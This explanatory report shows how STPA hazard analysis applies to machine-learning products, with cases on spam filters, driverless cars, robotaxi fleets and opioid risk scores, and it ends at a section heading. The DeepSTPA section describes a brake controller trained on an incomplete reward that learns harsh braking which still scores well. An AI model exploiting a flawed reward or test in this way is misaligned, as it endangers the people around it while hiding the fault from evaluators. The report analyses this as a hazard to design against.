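# STPA hazard analysis of machine-learning systems: worked cases, findings and cost

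## What STPA is and how it differs from testing a model

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Engineers use it mainly in aviation, defence and the car industry. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, the commands they send and the information they get back, then looks for circumstances in which a command, or the lack of one, would lead to harm. Researchers have recently also applied STPA to products built on machine learning, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed these adaptations because it was unclear how well they worked or how far they carried over from one system to another.

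STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part has failed. STPA applies this idea to a system before an accident happens. The official guide is the *STPA Handbook* (2018) by Leveson and John Thomas, also of MIT.

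### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In one case Leveson uses to argue for the theory, a computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to the condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the program had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents went into the atmosphere.

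Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the release. The plant lacked a rule that the water valve must always be opened before the catalyst valve.

Leveson and Thomas collect several more accidents of this sort. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device worked as intended, but parked cars on the local ferries move with their engines off, so it disabled the rental cars on board. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to pull them ashore.

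Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different. Reliability is the probability that a part behaves according to its specification, and an engineer can measure it on the part alone. Nobody can judge whether a valve is safe without knowing the plant around it, because a valve that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another.

Software makes the gap wider. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software does not wear out or stop at random; it contributes to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. Machine learning complicates this a little, because nobody specifies a trained model's behaviour case by case. Developers usually specify how often it must be right. A classifier that must be right 99% of the time meets its specification if it is right 99.5% of the time, even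 though it gets one case in 200 wrong.

### The control loop

STAMP takes its concept of control from control engineering. A controller is any person, team, organisation or program that acts to keep a process within limits. According to Leveson, it needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out what state the process is in. For example, a household thermostat's goal is the temperature set on the dial. It acts by switching the heating on and off, its model is little more than the current temperature, and a thermometer keeps that model up to date.

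In STPA, the controller's commands to the process are called control actions, and the information that comes back is called feedback. The process model is what a human controller believes about the state of the process, or the values a program has stored about it. The control algorithm determines the next control action from the process model. For people, it consists of procedures, training and experience.

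Problems often start when the process model stops matching reality. Leveson mentions major accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators sent a command to a valve and their panel wrongly indicated that it had responded. The indicators were wired to show whether the valve had power, not what position it was in. The operators then made decisions that would have been sensible if the panel had been right.

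A machine-learning model can sit at several points in this loop. It can be the controller itself, as in a car that brakes without the driver, or it can only advise a person. Leveson argues that advisory software still controls the process indirectly and that its errors can lead to accidents. She therefore rejects the argument, sometimes made by developers, that such software is not safety-critical because a human makes the decision.

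Trained models are also harder to fit into the diagram than conventional software. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), notes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting when the controller is a neural network. Qi and colleagues extend the control loops to cover how developers build the model.

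### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. Other authors count three because they merge the first two, or five because they list writing safety requirements as a separate step, but the content is much the same.

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept. These are usually death and injury, but stakeholders can name anything they care about. For a pump that lets hospital patients dose their own painkillers, Thomas's *Introduction to STPA* (2020) lists death or serious injury, unrelieved pain, leaked patient data, and harm to the hospital's finances or reputation.

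After identifying the losses, the analyst identifies the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. Analysts separate the two because designers can't control everything that turns a hazard into a loss. For example, the number of deaths after a release from a nuclear plant depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers don't control. They do control whether radioactive material leaves the plant, so that is the hazard. The system boundary likewise encloses whatever the designers have some control over. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving components out of it. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and listing it as a hazard narrows the team's search to things that break. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too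 close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum separation.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions point down and feedback points up. For an airliner, air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the automation, and the automation is above the brakes and engines. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that anyone will obey the command or that the feedback will be accurate. Sometimes you can see a flaw from the drawing alone, such as a controller that has to give a command with no information to base it on.

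Next, the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, which the *Handbook* illustrates with an airliner's automatic brake:

- The controller does not give the action. The pilots have armed the autobrake, and it does not brake after landing.
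- The controller gives the action. The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The autobrake starts braking too many seconds after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or lasts too long. The autobrake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Duration matters only for continuous actions, like braking, and not for a single press of a switch. Leveson and Thomas call the list provably complete. A command of the wrong strength or in the wrong direction counts as a case of giving the action, so it doesn't need a separate entry.

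A complete UCA has five parts. In "the autobrake provides the brake command during a normal take-off", the autobrake is the source, "provides" is the type, the brake command is the control action, and "during a normal take-off" is the context. The fifth part links the UCA to the resulting hazard, which here is deceleration after it is too late to stop the take-off.

Most of the work in writing an unsafe control action (UCA) goes into the context. Whether braking is safe depends on when it happens, and designers would leave out an action that was always unsafe. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" is a badly formed UCA because the wrong registration is a possible cause of the action, and analysts identify causes in the last step. They also may not remove a UCA because a safeguard would catch it, since STPA considers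 the worst case, in which the safeguard fails too.

The last step produces loss scenarios, which describe why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct action would not be carried out. To explain an unsafe control action, the analyst works backwards through the controller, looking for a physical failure, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, or a process model that is wrong because feedback was false, late, misread or never part of the design. One of the *Handbook*'s scenarios describes why an armed autobrake might not brake during landing. The anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes in pulses, and for a moment the wheel speed can read zero. The reading is correct, but the brake controller registers the aircraft as stationary and sends no brake command. In the other kind of scenario, the command is correct but something else prevents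 it from working, such as a wet runway on which the wheels slide.

This step also has the least guidance. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for Finland's VTT research centre, finds the *Handbook* rather vague on it. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat applied STPA to a fleet of driverless haulers in a quarry and concluded that it cannot find accidents that arise from combinations of actions, or from machines whose internal states do not match, because it considers one control action at a time. That seems too strong for loss scenarios, since Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes and want each scenario to show how several factors combine. But the tables used to build the scenarios have one action per row, so finding the combinations depends a good deal on the analyst. Thomas (2024) estimates that becoming proficient takes about 40 hours of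 training.

### A spam filter that is right 99.5% of the time

This example and its numbers are invented. An email provider tests its spam filter on 10,000 messages, 6,000 genuine and 4,000 spam. The filter sorts 9,950 of them correctly, an accuracy of 99.5%. Of the 50 errors, 30 are spam messages that reach the inbox and 20 are genuine messages that go to a quarantine folder. The provider deletes messages in that folder after 30 days.

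One loss is that a recipient loses money or a legal right (L-1). The matching hazard is that a genuine message has a deadline and the service keeps it where the recipient does not see it (H-1). The system includes the filter, the mailboxes, the recipients and the team that maintains the filter, but not the senders or their deadlines.

In the control structure, the filter controls the flow of mail, and its main control action is to quarantine a message. Its process model consists of a spam score for the message and a reputation for the sender. Recipients send feedback by clicking "Spam" on junk in the inbox or "Not spam" on a message in quarantine. The maintenance team sits above the filter, adjusts its threshold, and hears from recipients when they complain. Going through the four types for the action "quarantine" gives at least these UCAs:

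| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Does not provide | Quarantine | Hundreds of junk messages arrive around a genuine one with a deadline and bury it | H-1 |
| Filter | Provides | Quarantine | The message is genuine and has a deadline | H-1 |
| Filter | Provides too early | Quarantine | The check against the recipient's address book is still running, and the urgent message comes from a known contact | H-1 |
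| Filter | Applies too long | Quarantine | The message is genuine and its deadline is close | H-1 |

In one loss scenario for the UCA in which the filter quarantines a genuine message, a court starts sending its orders from a new address. The filter has no history for the address, and the wording resembles that of earlier fraudulent mail, so it quarantines an order. One click on "Not spam" would correct the mistake, but the button is inside the quarantine folder, where nobody in the office looks. The filter gets no correction and quarantines the court's next order too. The maintenance team receives no complaints and leaves the threshold unchanged, and after 30 days the service deletes the first order.

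The accuracy figure doesn't measure any of this. Suppose two offices use the same filter, which scores 99.5% on the same 10,000 test messages. People in one office check the quarantine folder every morning, but nobody in the other opens it. If the filter wrongly quarantines a court order, the first office can retrieve it with a click, while the second may miss it and face a lawsuit. A larger or better test set would not reveal this difference, because it lies outside the filter.

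Measuring accuracy in live use could even overstate it. Suppose the team estimates its error rate from clicks, and the next 10,000 messages contain the same 50 errors. Recipients report the 30 spam messages in their inboxes but none of the 20 genuine messages in a folder they never open. The team counts 30 errors and calculates an accuracy of 99.7%, higher than the true 99.5%, because it gets no feedback on the other 20.

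Better tests of the filter would help with part of the problem. A team that counted the two kinds of error separately would at least notice the 20 lost messages. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) noted that users care much more about losing good mail than about receiving spam, while developers usually train filters for overall accuracy. Their training methods, one of which gives good mail extra weight, let through up to 40% less spam at the same low rate of lost mail. Developers could use such a gain to lose fewer genuine messages instead. But any message the filter still misfiled would stay misfiled, because no one would correct it.

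Real mail services have run into the same gap in feedback. *The War Against Spam*, a paper on Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, takes the fact that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folder as a demonstration of high precision, meaning that nearly everything in the folder is spam. It later describes as a problem that many users hardly ever look there to report mistakes, which makes it hard to gather training data. This undercuts the claim of high precision, because the absence of complaints is weak evidence about what the folder contains if people do not look. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* studies the never-opened spam folder as a learning problem and finds that it can cripple some standard algorithms that learn from their mistakes.

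STPA can't show how common unopened spam folders are. *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports a Virus Bulletin poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, in which 52% said they regularly checked for false positives and 12% said they never did. Readers of a computer-security site are probably more careful than most people. STPA would produce the same scenario whether 12% or 90% of people never checked.

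The loss has a close precedent. A Florida law firm missed the deadline to appeal an order on attorney fees because its email system had apparently classified the order as spam and deleted it, as the ABA Journal reported in *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*. About $1 million was at stake, according to The Law for Lawyers Today (2017), and the system deleted the message without alerting anyone. In August 2017 an appeals court ruled that missing the deadline was not excusable neglect.

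### Two other ways to look for trouble

Model-centric evaluation means judging a machine-learning product by tests on the model itself, such as accuracy, fairness metrics or benchmark scores. Beyond accuracy, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) lists tests of fairness, interpretability, robustness when the data change, and resistance to inputs designed to fool the model. The same paper objects that developers have tended to treat such measurements as the target, when they are only proxies for certain risks. Hutchinson (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, identifies among the assumptions behind the usual practice that a model can be evaluated apart from its context and that different failures are equivalent. An accuracy score rests on both assumptions. It counts a misfiled court order and a misfiled newsletter as one error each, and so leaves out the real-world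 harm from false alarms and missed detections, which *System Analysis for Responsible Design of Modern AI/ML Systems* (2022) calls a critical question. In STPA the analyst starts from that harm, the model is one box in a larger diagram, and a UCA without a context is incomplete. But only a test on the filter can establish that it quarantines one genuine message in 300, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to launch. STPA doesn't produce such rates, though it can help the company identify what else to test, including whether anyone opens the quarantine folder.

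Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that many engineers already know. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, writes down how each can fail and what would follow, and ranks the results. Leveson and Thomas place it among the methods that take a system apart, examine the pieces separately and assume that accidents come from pieces that fail. An FMEA of the invented mail service would have rows for a server that crashes, a filter that mislabels a message, as happened to the court order, and a folder that runs out of space. The missing correction is harder to place because no part has failed. The folder stores what it should and the button works. A team that had listed "recipient checks quarantine" as a step would find the problem at once, but nobody in this service has been given that job, so there may be no step to list. With STPA, the analyst has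 drawn an arrow for the recipient's clicks and has to consider what happens when none arrive. Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, and researchers have begun to test such comparisons by experiment, as in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). FMEA's ranking, which basic STPA lacks, gives a team with limited time somewhere to begin, and Berger adds a risk priority number to STPA for that purpose.

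## Automated driving: the whole vehicle and the neural network inside it

Two researchers from the University of Stuttgart and three employees of the German company Continental applied STPA to the design of a car that Continental was developing, which was meant to drive without human input. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports 24 accidents (the paper's word for losses), 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and 129 loss scenarios, and gives a few examples of each.

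Their control structure centres on the driving platform, the software that decides where the car goes. It gets information from the car's sensors and from a backend, a remote system reached over a communication link. The platform plans the next manoeuvre, then works out a trajectory, a series of points in time, each with a position, speed, acceleration, direction and curvature. It sends the trajectory to a motion controller, which turns it into torque requests for the steering, brakes and engine.

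The totals are hard to compare with those of other analyses. *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) lists seven hazards and 98 UCAs for software from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, which lets vehicles coordinate with each other by radio. The Continental team had 25 times as many hazards and about a quarter as many UCAs. The vehicles differ, but the teams also counted different things. One of Continental's hazards is that the car receives wrong data about its surroundings, which the *STPA Handbook*, published a year after Continental's analysis, would treat as a cause of a hazard.

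### A highway and no valid trajectory

In the first UCA, the platform does not give the motion controller a valid trajectory while the car is driving too fast on a highway. The controller then has no valid path to convert into steering and braking commands. The linked hazard is that the car loses steering control.

In one loss scenario for this UCA, a lost connection keeps the car from communicating properly with the backend, so the platform receives wrong signals. The team's safety constraint for the UCA requires the platform to always provide a valid trajectory on a highway, and its constraint for the scenario requires the platform to receive correct data from the backend without delay while driving.

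The constraint about the backend isn't much use to a designer, because no company can guarantee that a moving car never loses its connection. The loss scenario leads directly to the question of what the car should do when the data stop, but the printed constraint doesn't cover this. Continental could meet a constraint on that behavior, for example that the car must be able to slow down and stop using only its own sensors.

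A perception benchmark, which measures how well software recognises objects in recorded sensor data, would not have revealed this problem, because the car may recognise everything around it and still have no valid path. Test driving would reveal it if a car happened to lose its connection at speed. Engineers could also cut the connection deliberately on a test track, but they would first have to think of doing so. Perception benchmarks are, however, designed to test for another hazard on Continental's list, in which the car doesn't detect a moving obstacle in front of it.

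### Fitting STPA to the car industry's standards

Carmakers already had their own way of looking for hazards. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It covers hazards that come from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues objected that a car can follow the standard and still be unsafe, because a hazard can arise when nothing malfunctions. They didn't want to replace the standard's procedure, though, so they ran the two methods in turns:

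1. STPA supplies the losses, the hazards and the control structure. These also define the "item", the standard's name for the system under study.
2. The HARA combines each hazard with a driving situation and rates the result.
3. STPA takes over the rated events and situations and uses them as contexts for the UCAs.
4. The loss scenarios and constraints go into the functional safety concept, the document in which the standard asks for the first safety requirements.

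The rating combines severity (how badly people could get hurt), exposure (how often the situation comes up) and controllability (how hard it would be for someone to prevent the harm). Together they give an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest development requirements. Losing steering control on a highway got the highest severity, medium exposure and the worst controllability, which gives level C.

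This gives STPA the ranking it lacks. It also helps with the process model. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues found no guidance on which variables to include, so they took variables such as road type, with values like highway, city and intersection, from the standard's list of driving situations.

In a driverless car, however, the ranking is less useful for deciding where to begin. No driver can step in, so the Continental team gave every event the worst controllability rating. At KTH, nearly every constraint also got the highest severity rating, because the test car had no airbags and relative speeds could reach 60 km/h. Most got the highest exposure rating too, because almost every controller was active in every manoeuvre. As a result, almost all the constraints were rated level D, the top priority.

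The KTH analysis changed the design. Oscarsson and colleagues revised the system's architecture several times while drawing the control structure, and they recommended adding a way to detect loss of traction. One of their UCAs was that the supervising software switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. Perception benchmarks don't cover this mistake because it lies between two pieces of software. An early test drive probably would have revealed it, but finding it on paper meant the team could fix it while still designing the module.

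Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call STPA effective and efficient, but they had no second team doing only the standard's analysis to compare against, and they didn't report how long the work took. They planned a follow-up study with Continental's safety engineers.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out, namely those that come from the limits of a working system or from misuse. Its subject is called "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). PlusAI, a developer of driverless trucks, combines the standard with STPA. *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)* (Lathi and Dingli, 2026) gives the example of a truck that brakes hard on a clear highway because an empty plastic bag blows across the lane. The UCA is that the driving system issues a braking command when none is required. In the loss scenario, the perception software mistakes the bag for a solid obstacle.

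They then split the scenario into three parts taken from ISO 21448. The functional insufficiency is that the software can't reliably judge whether light, windblown debris is dangerous. The triggering condition is the bag. The functional scenario is a truck at highway speed with a car close behind. From these they derive a requirement that the perception software distinguish light, harmless debris from physical obstacles.

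Engineers can train and test for this requirement, unlike "prevent unintended braking". But it leaves out the car behind, which is a large part of the danger. The *Handbook*'s form would include that car in the UCA's context: the truck brakes hard at highway speed with a car close behind and no obstacle ahead. That version suggests a second requirement, about how hard the truck may brake when another vehicle is following closely and the software isn't sure what it has detected.

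Enough highway miles, or a perception benchmark with enough plastic bags in it, would expose the wrong classification, but the benchmark would not single out the mistakes made with a car close behind. In Lathi and Dingli's other example, engineers discover the problem through driving, when a truck slows more than necessary in a cloud of dust from a construction site. The analysis then ensures that they follow it up, by adding the dust to the STPA model and the simulations.

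### The network as a single box

PlusAI's printed chain ends at the software limitation and doesn't include the reason the network mistakes a bag for an obstacle. The training data may contain too few bags, or somebody may have labelled them badly. Continental's published diagram likewise covers a car in operation and includes nobody who collects data or trains a model.

This is common, according to the survey by Qi and colleagues. They started with 144 papers on STPA and learning or autonomous systems, and discarded those that mentioned STPA only in passing or didn't really combine the two subjects. The first version of the survey covers 29 papers and a later one 31, including a companion paper by Abdulkhaleq on automated vehicles. Of the 29, nine deal with road vehicles and five with autonomous ships. The rest include drones, factory robots, a crane and a smart television.

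Sixteen of the 29 papers modified STPA. Some combined it with an older method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the failures that could produce it. Others extended it to security or privacy, or added model checking, in which a program searches a formal model of the system for forbidden states. The other 13 used STPA unchanged. Most of the papers produced safety requirements, and four also derived test cases.

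Qi and colleagues identify two gaps in the 29 studies. First, 27 of them examine only the system in operation, although the cause of a machine-learning error may lie in the data or the training. Second, none examines the parts of a software component, so a neural network with dozens of layers is treated as a single unit.

The survey is weaker evidence of how well STPA works on trained models because it uses "learning-enabled" loosely. Its search also accepted any paper with "robots" or "vehicle" in the title or abstract, and several of the included papers are mainly about control architectures or privacy.

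### DeepSTPA on an emergency brake

Qi and colleagues developed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. They first tried it on an underwater robot that detects obstacles with YOLOv3, an image-recognition network. In the later version, they applied it to a car's automatic emergency braking system, whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning.

The brake controller is a deep Q-network. For each situation *s* and each possible action *a*, it estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total expected reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. It picks the action with the highest estimate. During training it drives in a simulator, where a reward function written by the developers adds points for good outcomes and subtracts them for bad ones, such as collisions.

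DeepSTPA keeps the usual steps of STPA but uses a much larger control structure, which follows the model's lifecycle from left to right. For the underwater robot, the first stage was preparing the data. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so for the brake the first stage is preparing the environment, where the developer designs the reward function and the simulated traffic. Training, evaluation and deployment follow. The ordinary STPA diagram of the car in operation appears only at the deployment stage. The larger control structure also runs from top to bottom, from the braking component to the network and then to the network's layers.

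The analyst then checks each arrow, including those from the developers, against the four UCA types. For machine learning, Qi and colleagues split "provides the action" into four cases, in which the action is wrong, invalid, incomplete or perturbed. They give five labelled UCAs for the brake. The last column below was added for this report and is a judgement of how each error would show up in testing.

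| UCA | Where it occurs | Found by plain STPA? | Would tests of the trained brake show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | Preparing the environment | No | Only if the tests cover the missing goal |
| A hyperparameter (a training setting) is wrong | Training | No | Usually, as poor braking |
| The brake component does not give the correct signal | Operation | Yes | Yes |
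| A layer's window or step is too large | Inside the network | No | Yes, as missed obstacles, but not the reason |
| The action with the highest estimate is not the best one | Inside the network | No | Yes, as wrong braking decisions |

DeepSTPA adds four unsafe control actions to the one that plain STPA finds. Qi and colleagues don't give totals for either method, so these are the only counts available.

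The incomplete reward function is the most interesting of the four. Suppose the developers subtract points when the car hits something in front but forget to do so when it is hit from behind. The network could learn to brake hard even when an obstacle is unlikely. If the simulator has no following traffic, or the final test uses the same reward, this behaviour will score very well. A benchmark for recognising obstacles wouldn't reveal the error either, but driving on the road would, possibly through a rear-end collision.

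The two UCAs inside the network are less convincing. One concerns a convolutional layer, which slides a small window across the image. If the window moves four pixels at a time instead of one, both horizontally and vertically, it covers about a sixteenth as many positions, and a distant pedestrian may barely affect the layer's output. But whether the step is too large depends on the images and the rest of the network, so someone has to train and test the model to find out.

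The other concerns the estimates. If the network estimates 8 for coasting and 7 for braking when the true values are 3 and 7, the car coasts (these numbers are invented). Qi and colleagues give four possible causes: the model generalises badly, it hasn't balanced trying new actions (exploration) against repeating good ones, it needs too many examples, or it gets rewards too rarely. Their requirements are to vary the training data, balance exploration, replay past experiences during training and add intermediate rewards. These are standard techniques that a reinforcement-learning engineer would probably have used anyway, and the paper's description of the training stage already includes an exploration policy and a store of experiences to replay.

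Neither item is a UCA under the *Handbook*'s rules. A layer's window size is a reason why the brake component might give the wrong signal, not a command given in some context. It would therefore belong in a loss scenario for the UCA that plain STPA had already found. An analyst who knew neural networks could have put it there without a new method.

In STPA, an analyst can model the development team as a controller like any other. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the original method cannot find the errors in the reward function and the training settings because it doesn't model development. But 27 of 29 studies didn't model development, so a method that requires analysts to do it could still make a difference.

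Qi and colleagues rate their own method, DeepSTPA, against plain STPA in a table. They say plain STPA identifies hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they rate time, cost and difficulty as low for plain STPA and high for DeepSTPA. They didn't have two teams analyse the same brake and compare the results.

### End-to-end driving

In newer, end-to-end driving systems, developers train the whole chain from camera image to steering command together, so an analyst who draws the model as one box puts nearly all of the car's decisions inside it. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies an extended STPA to such a system for highways, where the car drives itself but must hand control back to the driver when it reaches its limits. The paper divides the model into perception, navigation, and prediction with planning, and follows it through five stages, from designing the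 training scenes to deployment.

Kou and colleagues started from four losses and six hazards and list 14 unsafe control actions as examples. Eleven occur before deployment. In one, the developers leave the strong contrast at tunnel entrances and exits out of the training scenes. In another, they optimise the model so heavily for efficient cruising that merging at ramps becomes less safe. Kou and colleagues say that an analysis limited to operation would have missed most of the 14, which is true almost by definition because 11 occur before operation begins. They didn't run the ordinary, operation-only analysis to see how many of the same problems it would have identified as causes.

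Testing would catch several of these UCAs. A benchmark that includes debris on the road shows whether the model overlooks small obstacles, and a recording from a tunnel shows whether it handles the change in light. Testing would not catch the UCA in which the evaluation software scores emergency manoeuvres too highly, because the fault is in the test itself and produces good scores. More driving might expose it, but emergencies are rare.

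Perception benchmarks can't test the warning to the driver either. In one UCA, the car detects that it has reached the limits of where it can drive safely but does not ask the driver to take over. The listed causes include slow communication, badly chosen thresholds and a warning that isn't noticeable enough at high speed. Testing whether drivers notice a warning requires an experiment with drivers.

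Kou and colleagues rate the cost of plain STPA as high, the same as for their own method, but Qi and colleagues rate it as low. Neither paper reports the hours spent, so these ratings are opinions.

### Many cars and one wireless network

Other problems only appear when several cars are on the road together. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco disrupted wireless communication and left robotaxis from Waymo, the largest American operator, stopped at several intersections. Three months later, Pimentel and Guska (2026), of the consulting firm Omnex, presented *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* at MIT's annual STAMP workshop. It analyses a general model of a robotaxi fleet.

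The analysis lists congestion at the intersection and blocked emergency responders as its first two losses, followed by crashes and injured pedestrians. In the control structure, a fleet operator directs remote operators, who advise the cars, and all of this control runs over the wireless network. The traffic lights depend on the power grid. An analyst can see from the diagram, before writing any unsafe control actions, that a large blackout can take away both the signals that the cars obey and the connection to the people who are supposed to help them.

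The loss scenarios include a power cut, a wireless outage, slow communication and overloaded remote operators. In one UCA, a remote operator tells a car that a red light is green. Another UCA, "timid driving behavior", is hard to act on because it doesn't specify a context. Timid driving is often right at a dark intersection and becomes a problem when many cars do it at once. Pimentel and Guska propose that the cars negotiate among themselves and follow fallback rules when an expected answer doesn't arrive.

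The analysts knew what had happened before they started, so their list of scenarios doesn't prove that STPA would have predicted the standstill. But neither perception benchmarks nor mileage had prevented it. A benchmark tests one car's software at a time. Waymo had passed 100 million autonomous miles well before the blackout, but that total provides little evidence about an event that affects the whole fleet at once.

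An earlier accident shows the same limit for a single car. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian. The software did not detect that she was pinned underneath, and the car pulled over, dragging her 20 feet (Bauranov, 2026, *Crash Course for Robotaxis*). Pulling over after a collision is normally the safe thing to do. The UCA would be that the car pulls over while a person is underneath it.

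We can't know whether an analyst would have anticipated this, but STPA requires the analyst to ask when pulling over is dangerous. Perception benchmarks usually measure how well a system recognizes objects around a car, not under it. Driving on public roads revealed the problem, but someone was severely injured. Eight months later, according to Bauranov, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and also tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it.

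Cruise's crash report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In a control structure that includes the regulator, such a report is feedback. This one gave the regulator a false picture of how the car had behaved, a failure that no test of the driving software covers.

### What the developers publish

Several developers mention STPA in their safety documents but publish almost nothing about what it found. The clearest recent description is in the safety framework released in August 2026 by Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox (2026) lists STPA alongside FMEA, fault trees and the HARA from ISO 26262, and explains one use of it in some detail.

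That use concerns the remote staff who help a car when it asks for assistance. They can approve or suggest a different route, for example, but they don't drive. Zoox uses STPA and its operating experience to work out how this assistance could go wrong. It uses the resulting scenarios to design the staff's screens and to train and test the staff. STPA is a sensible method here because perception benchmarks and mileage totals wouldn't identify a confusing screen.

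Zoox combines all its risks into an estimate of how many miles its cars drive per collision, injury and death. The estimate includes mistakes by remote staff and faults in their tools. Zoox doesn't explain how it turns an STPA scenario into a number, and it publishes no control structure, UCAs or loss scenarios. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026) points out that the company also withholds the estimate itself.

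The recall in that headline covered all 105 of Zoox's robotaxis. One of them had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. A perception test that included smoke might have caught this, and so might a hazard analysis, since "the car continues towards an emergency scene" is a fairly obvious UCA. Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether Zoox's analysts missed the problem or found it and the solution didn't work. According to The Next Web, Zoox had driven only about three million autonomous miles, so it relies more on analysis than Waymo does.

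Waymo uses established engineering processes and also addresses safety challenges specific to automated vehicles, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023) build on those methods in their account of Waymo's safety case. Waymo (2025) set out twelve criteria for deciding whether its cars are ready, on the grounds that no single metric or method is enough. By that reasoning, neither mileage nor hazard analysis is sufficient on its own.

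Other companies emphasize methods other than STPA. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2021) includes STPA in its list of abbreviations, which doesn't prove that the company made much use of it. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) lists comprehensive FMEAs among the company's key safety improvements. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) describes the truck developer's hazard analysis in terms of ISO 26262 and the company's own method, which resembles SOTIF.

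The British software company Codethink worked with John Thomas of MIT on an STPA of a software platform for autonomous vehicles and published the work, including its history, in a public repository. Codethink says in *Open source safety requirements analysis for autonomous vehicles based on STPA* that, as far as it knows, no one had done this before for detailed system-level safety requirements.

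Until more companies do the same, a mention of STPA in a safety document is weak evidence. Since March 2025, the standard SAE J3307 has defined what an analysis must contain to count as STPA. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, used it to audit a government-funded project on an important information system, where a talented team had worked for several years with disappointing results. The team had used the vocabulary of STPA but skipped most of the work. Of the 70 items in the audit, two didn't apply, 57 scored zero, ten were partly addressed, one was mostly addressed and none was complete.

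The comparison is a little unfair, because the standard didn't exist when the team began. Thomas also helped develop STPA, and blaming poor execution protects the method's reputation. But buyers and regulators can still follow the audit's example and ask a driverless-car company that mentions STPA whether anyone has checked its analysis against J3307, and how it scored.

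## Opioid risk scores: a model trained toward the wrong goal

Every US state has a prescription drug monitoring program, a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Opioids are strong painkillers, such as oxycodone and morphine, that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. In many states, a doctor or pharmacist who looks up a patient also sees a risk score from a machine-learning model. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) reports that 27 programs include such scores and that five of the seven largest pharmacy businesses require their pharmacists to use one. The dominant product, NarxCare from Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health), gives scores from 000 to 999.

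Jatho and colleagues, of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wanted to know whether STPA could find social and ethical harms as well as accidents. An earlier workshop version of the case, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), addressed the same question. Staffing was a real cost, since the team had seven people: five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. The team credits the sociologist with improving both this analysis and their second one, on police face recognition.

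The analysts had no access to a scoring system or its data, so they used public operating manuals, pharmacy workflows, legal documents, training material and research that had rebuilt similar models. These sources were enough to map who controls whom, but not to check what the commercial model is trained to predict, which matters for their main finding.

### Thirty losses and two control loops

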